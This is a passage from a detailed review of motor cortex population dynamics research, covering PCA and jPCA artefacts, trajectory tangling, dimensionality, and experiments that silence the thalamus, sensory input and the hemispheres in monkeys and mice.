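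Much of the turnover was in which cells the electrodes picked up, so the result does not show that the brain keeps its population activity stable while individual cells change their roles. Jensen, Harpaz and colleagues (2022), in *Long-term stability of single neuron activity in the motor system*, followed the same neurons continuously for weeks in rats performing practised movements and found that single cells were highly stable. If single cells are that stable, their stability would be enough to explain a stable population.

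Comparing different animals avoids this problem, since two monkeys have no neurons in common. *Preserved neural dynamics across animals performing similar behaviour* (Safaie, Chang and colleagues, 2023) aligned 126 pairs of sessions from three monkeys making the same eight reaches. The correlations between aligned sessions were nearly as high as those between two halves of one monkey's session. A decoder trained on one monkey predicted another's hand movements almost as well as one trained on that other monkey. The match also appeared while the monkeys were planning a reach, before they moved, and during up to 29 different kinds of reach to unpredictable targets. It was weaker in mice pulling a joystick, whose movements were less consistent.

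The alignment preserves the relations among the paths for different movements. *Progressively shifting patterns of co-modulation among premotor cortex neurons* explains that in both monkeys' brains, the path for a reach at 0 degrees lies closer to the path for 45 degrees than to the path for 180 degrees. A researcher can describe this relation without referring to individual cells. The shared description is partial, however, because the ten latent variables captured about 60 percent of the variance in the monkeys' activity, and the reported correlations are averages over the four best-matched dimensions. Each pair of sessions also needs its own transformation, which depends on the cells in the sample.

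Safaie and colleagues tested whether similar movements necessarily produce similar paths of population activity. They trained artificial networks to produce the same reaches, and penalised some of them for activity that resembled the others'. The penalised networks still reached accurately, but their activity aligned much less well, and training had changed their connections in different ways. The same behaviour can therefore come from different population activity, as it can from different conductances in the crab. The researchers suggest that activity is similar across monkeys because a shared programme of development constrains their circuits.

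Both alignment studies use the term "latent dynamics" for the paths, not for the rule that generates them. Two animals could therefore share a path but follow different rules. In the two-dimensional example, the state traces the same circle whether *h* moves it around or *h* is zero and the input *u* does. Telling these cases apart requires measuring or disturbing the input.

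## Whether the population patterns are products of the analysis, 2016 to 2024

A circular path in state space can appear even when the recorded neurons have no influence on one another. Suppose four neurons respond to the same wave, which repeats every 400 milliseconds, but with different delays. With *w* = 15.7 radians per second, as before, a neuron with delay *d* has the activity

cos(*wt* − *wd*) = cos(*wd*) cos(*wt*) + sin(*wd*) sin(*wt*)

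So each neuron's activity is a mixture of one cosine wave and one sine wave, and its delay sets the proportions:

| Delay | Amount of cosine | Amount of sine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 1 | 0 |
| 50 ms | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 100 ms | 0 | 1 |
| 150 ms | −0.71 | 0.71 |

PCA finds these two waves. Multiplying each neuron's activity by its amount of cosine and adding the results gives 2 cos(*wt*), and doing the same with the amounts of sine gives 2 sin(*wt*). Plotted against each other, the two sums would trace a circle even if the four neurons were in four different animals.

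The shared signal doesn't need to be a wave either. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* works through a bell-shaped signal *z*(*t*) that each neuron *i* follows with its own strength *a*ᵢ and a small shift in time *τ*ᵢ. If the shifts are small,

*a*ᵢ*z*(*t* + *τ*ᵢ) ≈ *a*ᵢ*z*(*t*) + *a*ᵢ*τ*ᵢ*z*′(*t*)

where *z*′ is the slope of the signal. The population therefore seems to have two latent variables, the signal and its slope. For a standard bell curve, the pair goes from (0.14, 0.27) through (0.61, 0.61), (1, 0) and (0.61, −0.61) to (0.14, −0.27). This is most of a loop, although every neuron simply rose and fell once. In recordings from a working-memory task, the second and third components of the decision signal looked like the first and second derivatives of the leading one. The paper regards them as likely artefacts, because the cells came from separate sessions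 in which the animals' responses began at slightly different times.

Shinn (2023), in *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis*, showed that PCA can also produce waves from data that contain no oscillation. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, attribute this to smoothness, since almost all recorded data change gradually in time or space. Suppose a firing rate varies at random, with a correlation of 0.4 between neighbouring moments and none between moments further apart. Over five moments, the first principal component is proportional to 0.5, 0.87, 1, 0.87, 0.5, which is half a wave. The second is proportional to 0.87, 0.87, 0, −0.87, −0.87, which is a full wave. Together they account for 62 percent of the variance, and plotting one against the other gives a horseshoe.

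Phantom oscillations can be recognised because each component has its own frequency and the slower waves explain more variance. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) uses these features to check that the patterns inside an artificial network are not phantoms. The check is less decisive for brain recordings, because a real neural circuit can also produce slow, smooth waves.

### Tuned cells with delays

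Churchland and colleagues' rotation-finding method, jPCA, could be especially prone to finding spurious rotations. In their own tests, the activity of simulated velocity-tuned cells showed no rotation, but all those cells had the same delay relative to the movement. In real recordings, the best-fitting delays vary from cell to cell with a standard deviation of about 70 milliseconds.

Michaels and colleagues therefore simulated 200 velocity-tuned cells during reaches in 13 directions and gave the delays a standard deviation of 72 milliseconds. The rotation-only matrix now explained 79 percent as much of the change in state as an unrestricted matrix did, compared with 77 percent in one of the original monkey datasets. Someone who saw only the jPCA results could have mistaken the simulated cells for recorded neurons.

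To separate the two explanations, they devised a covariance-matched permutation test. It has three steps:

1. For each cell separately, shuffle which response belongs to which reach. Cell 1's response to a leftward reach might now carry the label "up", while cell 2's carries the label "right".
2. Swap further pairs of labels, keeping only the swaps that bring the covariances between cells closer to their original values, until the match passes 95 percent.
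3. Run jPCA on the result, and repeat the whole procedure up to 1,000 times.

The shuffling leaves every cell's delay intact, so the rotation should remain if delays cause it. But if each reach has its own starting point, shared by all the cells, shuffling the reaches should weaken the rotation.

For the tuned cells, 71 percent of the shuffled datasets rotated more strongly than the original. Fewer than one in 1,000 did for the monkey data, for cells simulated from the two-oscillation model of muscle activity, and for an artificial network trained to make the reaches. The figure was 9 percent for a population tuned to position and acceleration as well as velocity, so the test separated that model from the monkey data less clearly.

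The artificial network also provided a counterargument for the dynamical view. Its units had no fixed tuning or built-in delays, and their preferred directions changed during a reach. But when Michaels and colleagues fitted a standard velocity-tuning model to the units, it explained 63 percent of the variance on average, and the fitted delays varied widely, much like those physiologists had reported for real cells. A population vector computed from the units also predicted the reaches well. So the varied delays behind the alternative explanation could be a product of fitting tuning curves to a dynamical system.

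Michaels and colleagues offered their test as an additional control, not as conclusive evidence. It would miss a real rotation if every reach began at the same phase. It also needed more than about 30 neurons and more than eight kinds of reach to detect the rotation in the monkey data, and many reaching experiments use only eight targets.

### Surrogate data

Elsayed and Cunningham (2017), in *Structure in neural population recordings*, developed a more general control. They generated surrogate datasets that match a recording's averages and covariances but are otherwise as random as possible. These statistics are taken across times, to capture smoothness; across neurons, to capture shared responses; and across conditions, to capture the similarity between, say, two leftward reaches. *Network dynamics underlying OFF responses in the auditory cortex* sets out the mathematics. The method chooses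 the probability distribution with the greatest entropy among all those that reproduce these statistics on average, so that it adds no further structure. A researcher then runs the same analysis on the recording and on many surrogates. *Neural ensemble dynamics in dorsal motor cortex during speech* explains that this tests whether rotation is surprising in data this smooth.

In the motor cortex, the monkeys' activity followed a linear dynamical rule more closely than the surrogate data did, so smoothness and ordinary correlations could not account for the result. This is strong evidence against phantom oscillations, but weaker evidence against an explanation based on delays. The surrogates preserve the covariance across neurons and across times, but not the link between the two, which includes each cell's own delay. A population of tuned cells with consistent delays could therefore also follow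 such a rule more closely than its surrogates.

A negative result also needs care, because the recording may simply include too few neurons. *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* reports that rotations significant in a full set of neurons were no longer significant when the researchers kept only as many neurons as they had muscle or movement signals.

Another comparison does not involve rotation. *Tensor Analysis Reveals Distinct Population Structure that Parallels the Different Computational Roles* arranges a recording in a three-dimensional array indexed by neuron, condition and time. Researchers can rebuild the array by mixing the responses of a few basic neurons or the patterns from a few basic conditions. If the cells follow a few external signals, a few basic neurons should be enough. If a fixed linear rule drives the population, a few basic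 conditions should be enough, because a starting state halfway between two others leads to a response halfway between theirs. Every dataset from the primary visual cortex was simpler to rebuild from basic neurons, and every dataset from the primary motor cortex was simpler to rebuild from basic conditions. Of the existing motor cortex models the paper tested, only dynamical ones matched the motor cortex result.

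### Sequences and travelling waves

In *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings of rotation dynamics*, Lebedev, Ossadtchi and colleagues (2019) argued that the rotation only reflected cells firing one after another. They took 218 units and 108 kinds of reach from one monkey in the 2012 study and sorted the units by when their average activity peaked. Activity passed through the sorted population in a wave, and the order stayed roughly the same from reach to reach. They then averaged the early, middle and late thirds of the population and plotted the three averages against one another. This produced loops without jPCA, and the loops remained when they shuffled the reaches separately for each cell.

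They also simulated cells that had no tuning but fired in a fixed order, with a random response size for each condition. At first jPCA returned noise. They blamed its preliminary step of subtracting each cell's average across conditions, which removes nearly all the activity when the conditions are so alike. When they started the sequence 150 milliseconds later in half of the conditions, jPCA returned circles. It did not return circles when all the cells fired at once, even with staggered starts.

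The disagreement is mainly about that preliminary subtraction. Lebedev and colleagues called it arbitrary, since the equation is supposed to describe the actual firing rates. Churchland and colleagues included it so that a sequence common to all reaches would not count as evidence. On this point the 2012 analysis is easier to defend. The subtraction removes most of the wave in the sorted plot and most of the loops that survived shuffling, and the simulation produced circles only after the staggered starts put some of the sequence back into the differences between conditions. Still, real reaches may differ in timing too, and the subtraction can't remove a sequence that starts earlier on some reaches than on others.

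Lebedev and colleagues also objected to the permutation test, suggesting that shuffling can leave data that jPCA handles badly for numerical reasons. That might explain why the rotation disappeared in some cases. But the tuned cells with delays went through the same procedure and kept their rotation, so it does not always destroy rotations.

They also used regression to turn the monkey's activity into a figure of eight, and it worked even on reaches they had left out when fitting it. The motor cortex presumably doesn't compute a figure of eight, so a circle obtained by similar means may be no better evidence of what it computes. However, the 2012 analysis fitted a rule that uses a point's two coordinates to determine where the curve goes next. A rule of that kind could not generate a figure of eight, because the curve crosses itself, and at the crossing the same coordinates lead in two different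 directions. The regression only required that the activity change reliably with time.

In *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling*, Kuzmina, Kriukov and Lebedev (2024) partly reconciled the two views. They distinguished the curved path of a single condition from what they call structural rotation, in which the paths for many conditions turn together. They showed mathematically that a travelling wave, in which cells peak in an orderly sequence, is sufficient but not necessary for a curved path. Structural rotation also depends on how much the conditions differ from one another compared with the variation within each.

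To measure structural rotation without first reducing the data's dimensions, they multiplied the cells' rates of change by the cells' activity to form a matrix, then examined its two leading eigenvalues, which describe its strongest effects. The imaginary part of these eigenvalues measures turning and the real part measures growth or shrinkage, each as a share of the whole spectrum. For the pure rotation in the previous section, the whole spectrum is imaginary. Skipping the reduction avoids a problem they had found with PCA, which sharpened bends in some paths and reversed the direction of others.

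They applied this measure, the gyration number, to 59 recordings from five datasets. Recordings from the motor and premotor cortex during reaching generally scored high. Mante and colleagues' prefrontal data, a recording from the supplementary motor area during grasping, and two shuffled versions of the 2012 data scored low. But a travelling wave fitted every dataset well. A wave alone therefore doesn't predict strong structural rotation, which partly supports Churchland and colleagues' insistence on comparing conditions.

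Kuzmina and colleagues concluded that rotations and travelling waves are typically the same phenomenon. If so, calling the activity a sequence doesn't refute the dynamical account, because a dynamical system can produce a sequence. Connections between cells produce the sequence of bursts in the crab's pyloric rhythm, whereas the four neurons at the start of this section produce a similar loop with no connections. A plot of average firing rates can't show which of these the motor cortex resembles, because it doesn't show what causes the delays.

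### How a task limits the number of dimensions

A similar doubt applies to the other main population result, that activity stays near a surface with few dimensions. *Neuroscience of Behavior* attributes the surface to the network's connections, but the experiment can limit how many patterns there are to find.

Gao and Ganguli (2015) argue in *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience* that the task limits how many dimensions neural activity can fill. Neural activity changes smoothly, so a short recording contains a limited number of distinguishable moments. If a reach lasts 600 milliseconds and firing rates take about 150 milliseconds to change appreciably, there are roughly four. Reaches in similar directions also produce similar activity, so if responses change appreciably every 90 degrees, a full circle of directions contributes another factor of four.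 The activity can then fill at most about 4 × 4, or 16, dimensions, whether researchers record 100 neurons or a million. They would learn little about the brain from finding ten dimensions, because the task allowed only 16.

Gao, Ganguli and colleagues later tested the theory on recordings from reaching monkeys and found that the dimensionality was not far below the limit. The theory also supports population analysis, because it implies that the number of neurons needed to recover the paths accurately grows only with the logarithm of the task's complexity, provided that the patterns are spread widely across cells. This helps to explain how a hundred cells out of many millions can give a reliable picture of a simple task.

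Researchers can get around the limit by comparing tasks. *Cortical population activity within a preserved neural manifold underlies multiple motor behaviors* describes recordings from the primary motor cortex during several arm and hand tasks. The cells' activity and the movements differed widely between tasks, but the manifolds had similar orientations, and one set of shared patterns strongly predicted muscle activity across the tasks. Smoothness within each task does not explain these similarities, or why Sadtler and colleagues' monkeys failed to produce activity outside the manifold when a reward depended on it. The tasks were still a small sample of what a monkey can do with its arm.

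### Ten thousand neurons, then a million

Researchers can also use more varied stimuli. Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues (2019), in *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, showed mice 2,800 natural images while recording about 10,000 cells in the primary visual cortex. They used calcium imaging, which measures a fluorescent signal that brightens when a cell fires. They showed each image twice, found components in the responses to the first showing, and counted only the variance that recurred in the second, so noise could not add dimensions.

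The variance fell off as a power law, with the *n*th component holding about 1/*n* as much as the first. If this held exactly for 2,800 components, the first ten would contain 34 percent of the variance and the first 100 would contain 61 percent. This curve has no natural cutoff, so the number of dimensions depends on the measure. Counting the components needed to reach 90 percent of the variance, a common method, would give about 1,200. The participation ratio, another standard measure, divides the square of the summed variances by the sum of their squares and would give 44. Humphries warns that such innocuous-looking choices can make either the strong or the weak view of dimension reduction appear true.

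Variance fell more steeply across components for simpler stimuli, in line with Gao and Ganguli's argument. Stringer and colleagues proved that if the stimuli vary along *d* dimensions and the response changes smoothly with them, the variance of the *n*th component must fall faster than 1/*n* to the power 1 + 2/*d*. For gratings that differ only in angle, *d* is 1 and the power is 3, which would put more than 99 percent of the variance in the first ten components. For natural images, *d* is very large and the power approaches 1, close to the measured value. The visual cortex therefore seems to use about as many dimensions as it can without letting tiny changes in an image cause large changes in the response.

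In *Simultaneous, cortex-wide dynamics of up to 1 million neurons reveal unbounded scaling of dimensionality*, Manley, Lu and colleagues (2024) recorded up to a million cells across the mouse cortex. The mice behaved spontaneously with their heads held still, so no short, repeated task limited the number of dimensions that could be found. The researchers divided the cells into two groups and looked for patterns in one that reliably went with patterns in the other, which excludes noise specific to a single cell. The number of these reliable patterns, or dimensions, kept rising as they included more cells, with no sign of levelling off. Half of the variance lay in 16 dimensions related to the animal's behaviour. Most of the remaining dimensions had no obvious link to anything the mouse was doing or sensing.

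These experiments rule out a general claim that cortical activity has only a few dimensions, but they are less informative about reaching. Imaging a million cells took about half a second per pass, longer than the 200 milliseconds in which Churchland and colleagues had measured rotation. Activity in a monkey's motor cortex during a practised movement may also differ from activity in the visual cortex of a mouse looking at pictures, or across the whole cortex of a mouse given no task.

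"Low-dimensional" can still be accurate if researchers say what they are counting. It may mean that a few directions hold most of the variance in a particular task. It may mean that a few numbers locate any state, even if the surface curves through more dimensions, like the bowl in the first section. Or it may mean that a few combinations of cells are enough to predict muscle activity.

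## Whether motor cortex dynamics form a closed description, 2018 to 2026

The loops in motor cortex activity could be real even if the latent variables do not form a closed description, one in which their present values are enough to predict their next ones. In a closed description, knowing the motor cortex's input from the senses and other brain areas would hardly improve that prediction, and the dimensions that researchers discard would not influence the ones they keep.

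Few real systems would meet these conditions in full, so weaker results matter too. As before, *x* is the population's state and *u* is outside input. A closed description has a rule d*x*/d*t* = *f*(*x*). A description that is closed given its inputs has a rule d*x*/d*t* = *f*(*x*, *u*), and a researcher has to measure *u* to use it. Any activity is closed given its inputs if the inputs can produce all of the change in *x*, so it matters how much of that change they produce.

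A description can also predict activity without being closed. Suppose a camera films a swinging pendulum and produces two electrical signals, one for the pendulum's position and one for its velocity. The signals trace a loop, and their present values predict their next ones almost perfectly. But if an experimenter adds a voltage to one of them, the signals return to the path set by the pendulum as soon as the voltage stops, rather than continuing around the loop from the altered point. An experimenter can't distinguish this case from closure by recording only undisturbed activity.

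### Trajectory tangling

Closure has one consequence that researchers can check without disturbing anything or knowing the rule *f*. A closed population can't trace a path like Lebedev and colleagues' figure of eight, which leaves its crossing point in two directions. In 2018 Mark Churchland's laboratory at Columbia University turned this idea into a measure called trajectory tangling:

*Q*(*t*) = max over *t*′ of |ẋ(*t*) − ẋ(*t*′)|² / (|*x*(*t*) − *x*(*t*′)|² + *ε*)

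Here ẋ(*t*) is the velocity of the state through state space, and *ε* is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The fraction is large when two states are close together but have different velocities. *Q*(*t*) is the fraction's largest value over all other moments *t*′, in the same movement or a different one.

The figure of eight is highly tangled at its crossing. If the horizontal position is cos *t* and the vertical position is sin 2*t*, the path passes through (0, 0) twice, with velocity (−1, −2) the first time and (1, −2) the second. The squared difference between the velocities is 4 and the distance between the states is zero, so with *ε* at 0.01 the fraction is 400. Adding a third signal, 0.5 sin *t*, separates the two states by a distance of 1, because the signal is 0.5 on the first pass and −0.5 on the second. The fraction then falls to about 4. The muscles can still receive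 the figure of eight if the third signal is output-null, meaning that it doesn't affect them.

The Simons Foundation's *Untangling Neurons* (2017) uses a similar example, a hand drawing a figure of eight in the air, to explain why Churchland expected motor cortex to contain large, simple patterns that don't look like muscle commands. On this view, the extra patterns keep the commands unambiguous.

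To test the idea, the laboratory trained two monkeys to move through a virtual landscape by turning a hand pedal forwards or backwards, for between half a turn and seven turns. The researchers recorded 103 motor cortex neurons in one monkey and 109 in the other, as well as arm and shoulder muscle activity. Pedalling backwards reverses the order of the forces, so muscle activity moved through its state space in opposite directions for forward and backward pedalling. The largest patterns in motor cortex activity rotated the same way for both. When tangling was measured in eight dimensions, motor cortex activity was less tangled than muscle activity at 99.9 percent of moments in one monkey and 96.6 percent in the other.

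Tangling also differed between brain areas, not only between neurons and muscles. Activity in the part of the somatosensory cortex that receives signals about the body's position was more tangled than motor cortex activity during the same task, and so was activity in the visual cortex of animals watching films. Higher tangling makes sense in sensory areas, because the same image can be followed by different images on different occasions. Tangling was also low in the motor cortex of reaching monkeys and, a little less clearly, of mice.

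The laboratory's results with artificial networks suggest that low tangling might protect against noise. Networks that had to produce a figure of eight along a highly tangled internal path failed when the researchers added even a little noise, which could push the state onto the wrong branch. Networks with less tangled paths tolerated much more noise. *Motor cortex activity across movement speeds is predicted by network-level strategies* extends the test to movements at different speeds, because a good account of the motor cortex should predict its activity in new situations, as tuning to velocity does.

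Still, low tangling is a weaker condition than closure. Inputs could push a population along an untangled path, as the pendulum does with the camera's signals. A signal that rose steadily with time would untangle any single movement, because no two moments would share a state. The measure also uses averages over many trials, so it doesn't show whether a small departure on one trial affects what happens next. High tangling is easier to interpret. It means the measured variables don't follow a smooth rule of their own, so the description is incomplete.

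### The supplementary motor area

Lara and colleagues found hardly any rotation in the supplementary motor area, which lies next to the motor cortex. Its activity might still follow another kind of rule, so they also searched each area for four dimensions in which activity followed a linear rule of any kind. In the motor cortex, the best rule explained 84 percent of the variance in the state's rate of change in one monkey and 76 percent in the other. In the supplementary motor area, the best rule explained 22 and 52 percent.

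These figures are somewhat too high for both areas, because the method searched for dimensions in which a linear rule would fit well. When Lara and colleagues used ordinary PCA instead, the rule explained 63 and 60 percent of the change in the motor cortex and 15 and 33 percent in the supplementary motor area. The rule still fit the motor cortex better, but it left more than a third of the change there unexplained.

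The supplementary motor area could still have a closed description despite the poor linear fit, because the rule governing its activity could be nonlinear or involve other dimensions. Its activity depended on whether the monkey was waiting for a cue, choosing its own moment or intercepting a moving target, so the area may track information that is barely needed for a short reach.

The pedalling task gives a better idea of what that information might be. During the middle turns of a long bout, activity in the motor cortex traced nearly the same loop on every turn, while activity in the supplementary motor area followed a helix, with each turn at a different position along it. A monkey that has to stop after seven turns needs to know how many it has done. If the motor cortex is in almost the same state on the third turn as on the fifth, that state can be used to predict the next fraction of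 a second but not when the pedalling will end. A description of the motor cortex alone can therefore be nearly closed over 200 milliseconds but fail over several seconds. The missing information presumably arrives as input, perhaps from the supplementary motor area.

### Grasping

Most of the evidence for orderly dynamics comes from movements of the whole arm. *Neural population dynamics in motor cortex are different for reach and grasp* (Suresh, Goodman and colleagues, 2020) studied the hand alone. A robot moved objects towards a monkey's hand, in 35 combinations of object and orientation, while the monkey kept its arm still and shaped its fingers to grasp them. The study compared these recordings with existing ones from two other monkeys that reached to eight targets.

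During grasping, the rotations were weak or absent, and an unrestricted linear rule in ten dimensions predicted changes in the state much less accurately than during reaching. The difference remained when the researchers matched the number of neurons, changed the smoothing and aligned the data to other events.

A linear rule might just be too simple for the hand, so Suresh and colleagues also used LFADS, an artificial network that estimates firing rates on the assumption that a dynamical system generated them. The system can be nonlinear and have many dimensions. If the assumption is right, the cleaned-up rates should give a better reading of the movement:

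| Movement | Variance explained from smoothed firing rates | Variance explained after LFADS |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 57% | 93% |
| Grasping | 37% | 46% |

Measurements of tangling supported the same conclusion. During reaching, activity in the motor cortex was less tangled than the arm's movements. During grasping, it was at least as tangled as the hand's movements and about as tangled as activity in the somatosensory cortex.

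Suresh and colleagues offered two explanations. Grasping might involve more input, or more disruptive input, which would push the population's activity off the path its own connections would produce. Or the dynamics might occupy more dimensions than their small samples of neurons could reveal. The second explanation is hard to rule out because they used 37 neurons for decoding, although adding latent variables stopped helping after about ten. They doubted that the hand itself was the reason, since other researchers had found rotations during reach-like pointing movements of the fingers.

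### Interrupting the thalamus

The motor cortex receives input from many places, much of it through the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain. Sauerbrei, Guo and colleagues tested whether the motor cortex needs this input once a movement is under way (*Motor cortex is an input-driven dynamical system controlling dexterous movement*). They trained mice to reach for, grab and eat a piece of food. They used optogenetics, which makes chosen cells respond to light, so that they could disturb the cortex or the thalamus at any moment.

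In one experiment, Sauerbrei and colleagues used light to hold the motor cortex of mice in an abnormal state, which stopped them from starting to reach. A closed population released from the same state should do the same thing every time. But when the light was switched off, the cortex immediately produced the activity pattern that controls reaching on some trials and failed to produce it on others. Sauerbrei and colleagues attributed the difference to inputs to the cortex. Hidden differences within the cortex might also contribute, since neurons that are equally silent can differ in voltage. Similarly, crab ganglia with identical rhythms responded differently to potassium.

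In the mice's successful reaches, cortical activity skipped its usual starting state. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that preparation must first bring the population to the right starting point.

Silencing the thalamus had a more direct effect. At whatever stage of the movement the silencing began, it disturbed cortical activity and stopped the hand from progressing to the target. The motor cortex therefore needs more than a starting state and a signal to go. But this alone doesn't show that the thalamus supplies the pattern. The cortex might need steady background excitation to run at all, or the sudden silencing might itself have upset the cortex, as with the zebra finches' song.

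Stimulating the thalamic fibres in the cortex at different rates showed that the timing of their input matters, which makes the steady-background explanation less likely. According to *Revisiting the “Paradox of Stereotaxic Surgery”*, pulses at 4 per second disturbed the reach with each pulse, 10 per second made the paw oscillate, and 40 per second nearly stopped it from moving. Simultaneous recordings also showed that thalamic activity and the current state of the cortex both helped to predict how cortical activity would change. A description closed given its inputs requires this, but it also requires the two together to account for nearly all the change, and a recording of some thalamic cells captures only part of *u*.

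The cortex also sends signals back to the thalamus, so "input" may be a misleading word for the signals it receives from there. A description of both regions together might be closed even if a description of either one alone is not. Sauerbrei and colleagues concluded that several strongly interacting brain regions generate the movement together.

Motor cortex activity depends on some pathways more than others. In *Disrupting cortico-cerebellar communication impairs dexterity*, Guo, Sauerbrei and colleagues (2021) stimulated mice's pontine nuclei, which carry signals from the cortex to the cerebellum. The mice usually still began their reaches, but the movements became less accurate or took longer. Cortical activity during the movement was largely preserved, even though the stimulation substantially disturbed the loop between the cortex and the cerebellum.

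Schwartz, Mao and Hasse (2026), in *Continuous input drives motor cortical dynamics during reaching*, attributed an even larger role to inputs. They built networks that combined artificial connections with recorded firing rates and received outside input from units that were active in brief episodes. The networks reproduced the recorded activity, including abrupt transitions between states, and the outside input produced these transitions, not the connections within the network. As with other network models, this shows only that the mechanism is possible, and other networks have reproduced motor cortex activity with little input during the movement. A model fitted to a small sample of neurons can also misidentify the source of their activity, because the effects of an unrecorded neighbour and a distant area look much the same in the recordings.

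### A loop through the arm

The senses are another source of input. When the arm moves, they signal its position and velocity, which trace loops when plotted against each other. *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* tested whether such signals could produce rotations like those in the motor cortex. The researchers trained artificial networks to control a simulated arm with two joints and six muscles. Each network had to bring the hand back after a sudden push, using information about the arm that arrived 50 milliseconds late.

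The networks' activity rotated, and a rotational rule fit it much better than it fit surrogate data. The researchers also trained networks without connections between the units of a layer. Activity could not circulate within a layer of these networks, but it still rotated, through a loop that ran out to the muscles, through the arm and back through the sensory signals. In the network with connections within its layers, a weighted sum of the sensory signals reproduced 99 percent of the variance in the rotating activity.

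So a population's activity can rotate, and pass the surrogate test, without the population containing the dynamics that a jPCA plot seems to reveal. In the extreme case, its activity is like the camera's signals and the arm is like the pendulum. Unlike the camera's signals, though, the network's activity moves the arm. The network and arm together can form a closed system, provided the description also includes signals still on their way from the arm.

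Monkeys doing a similar task had rotations in the somatosensory and parietal cortex as well as the motor cortex, which would be surprising if rotation were a signature of the motor cortex's own connections. During reaching, the rotation starts before the hand moves, so sensory feedback explains the start of the rotation less well than it explains activity later in the reach or in response to a push.

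Cutting the sensory nerves tests how much depends on this route. Voigt, Rau and colleagues (2026) did this in mice and recorded the voltage inside single motor cortex cells (*Somatosensory input drives membrane potential dynamics in motor cortex*). The mice could still reach, though more slowly. General changes in cortical state continued without sensation, so the brain must generate them centrally. But sensory input also drove part of the activity in intact animals.

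Kirk, Cai and Sauerbrei (2025), in *Cortical sculpting of a rhythmic motor program*, found a similar mixture in mice stepping over obstacles. Cortical activity that built up as an obstacle approached persisted when touch or vision was removed. The cortex also carried a signal that followed the walking rhythm, which the spinal cord produces largely by itself. A researcher who recorded only the cortex might think the cortex generated that rhythm, since the signal's past would predict its future very well.

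### Departures from the average path

Researchers often can't measure all the inputs, but they may be able to cancel them. Mante's laboratory developed a way to do this in 2023, based on the differences between repeated trials. Suppose one latent variable keeps 0.8 of its value at each step and receives the same unknown input *u* on every trial:

*x*(*t* + 1) = 0.8 *x*(*t*) + *u*(*t*)

On one trial the variable starts at 12 and on another at 8, so the average is 10 and the departures from it are 2 and −2. If *u* is 5 on both trials, the next values are 14.6 and 11.4, with an average of 13 and departures of 1.6 and −1.6. If *u* is −5 on both, the average falls to 3 but the departures are the same. The departures are multiplied by 0.8 whatever the input, so they reveal the internal rule. With several latent variables, the factor becomes a matrix that can change during a trial. The laboratory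 called the behaviour of these departures "residual dynamics".

The researchers applied the method to the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys that judged moving dots and answered with an eye movement. Departures from the average activity always faded, at rates that changed during the trial. The average activity rotated strongly when the monkeys moved their eyes, but the departures didn't behave as they should if connections within the prefrontal cortex produced that rotation. The researchers concluded that inputs from other areas probably drove the rotation.

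This was a different area and a different movement, so the result can't settle where the rotations in reaching come from. The laboratory also examined a weakness of the method in detail. If the input varies from trial to trial and its variations persist, the departures fade more slowly than the internal rule implies, and input from a rotating area can make them rotate. The results then describe the recorded area and the areas upstream of it together. The method can still show that a rotation in the average path doesn't establish a rotating rule.

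### Dimensions that researchers discard

So far the missing variables have been outside the recorded area. They can also be in the same cells, in combinations of activity that a researcher has left out because they vary little or don't correspond to anything in the task. Suppose a variable *z* represents an animal's decision and a leftover variable *r* represents nothing obvious:

*z*(*t* + 1) = 0.9 *z*(*t*) + 2 *r*(*t*) and *r*(*t* + 1) = 0.5 *r*(*t*)

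Start with *z* at 1 and *r* at either 0 or 0.1:

| Step | *z* if *r* starts at 0 | *z* if *r* starts at 0.1 | *r* in the second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 1.09 | 0.025 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 1.03 | 0.013 |

By the third step *r* has almost vanished, but the difference it made to *z* has grown to 0.3. PCA would probably discard *r*, and the decision variable would then seem unpredictable.

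*Neural dynamics outside task-coding dimensions drive decision trajectories through transient amplification* reports this kind of effect in artificial networks fitted to large recordings of neurons during a decision task. In these networks, activity outside the task-coding dimensions drove the variables that represented the decision. Because the evidence comes from fitted networks, it is open to the same doubts as Schwartz and colleagues' models. An experimenter could test the finding by disturbing activity outside those dimensions in an animal and checking whether the decision changes.

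If small, apparently meaningless combinations of cells change the outcome, that is a more serious problem for population-level description than a missing input from the thalamus. A researcher can account for the missing input by adding a few latent variables for the thalamus to the few that describe the motor cortex, but accounting for the combinations requires a fuller description of the cells themselves.

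### Silencing one side of the brain or both

Preparation is easier to test than movement, because the animal has to hold information for a second or more while nothing visible happens. In mice, the anterior lateral motor cortex is active on both sides of the brain while the animal waits to respond, and this activity predicts which response it will make. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment in which Li and colleagues (2016) silenced the region to find out what maintains the activity. When the researchers briefly silenced one side, activity there departed from its usual path, then quickly recovered. When they silenced both sides, it didn't recover by the end of the waiting period.

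After being silenced, one hemisphere recovered the information about the coming movement. If it had been a closed system, silencing would have erased that information for good, so the information must have come from outside. It did not recover when both hemispheres were silenced, which suggests that the information came from the other hemisphere. Either hemisphere can maintain the plan, and the connection between them lets one restore it in the other.

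In 2019, Hidehiko Inagaki and colleagues briefly disturbed activity in the same area. During the delay, activity moved towards one of two end points, one for each direction of movement, and it usually still got there after the disturbance. Occasionally it switched to the other end point, and the mouse then made the wrong movement. This is stronger evidence for closure than any forecast from undisturbed activity, because changing the state changed later activity and behaviour in the way the description predicts.

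Even so, the two hemispheres probably don't form a closed system. *Thalamic input to motor cortex facilitates goal-directed action initiation* describes earlier work showing that this area and the motor thalamus act together when mice prepare to lick. Thalamic input also helps start movements. According to *A cerebellar-thalamocortical pathway drives behavioral context-dependent movement initiation*, cortical output cells changed their activity much less without input from one part of the thalamus, too little to trigger a learned forelimb movement. Stimulating that input could start the movement without a cue. In a different behavioural context, the same stimulation produced highly variable movements, so the effect of the input depended on what else was happening in the brain.

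### Trying to run the activity backwards

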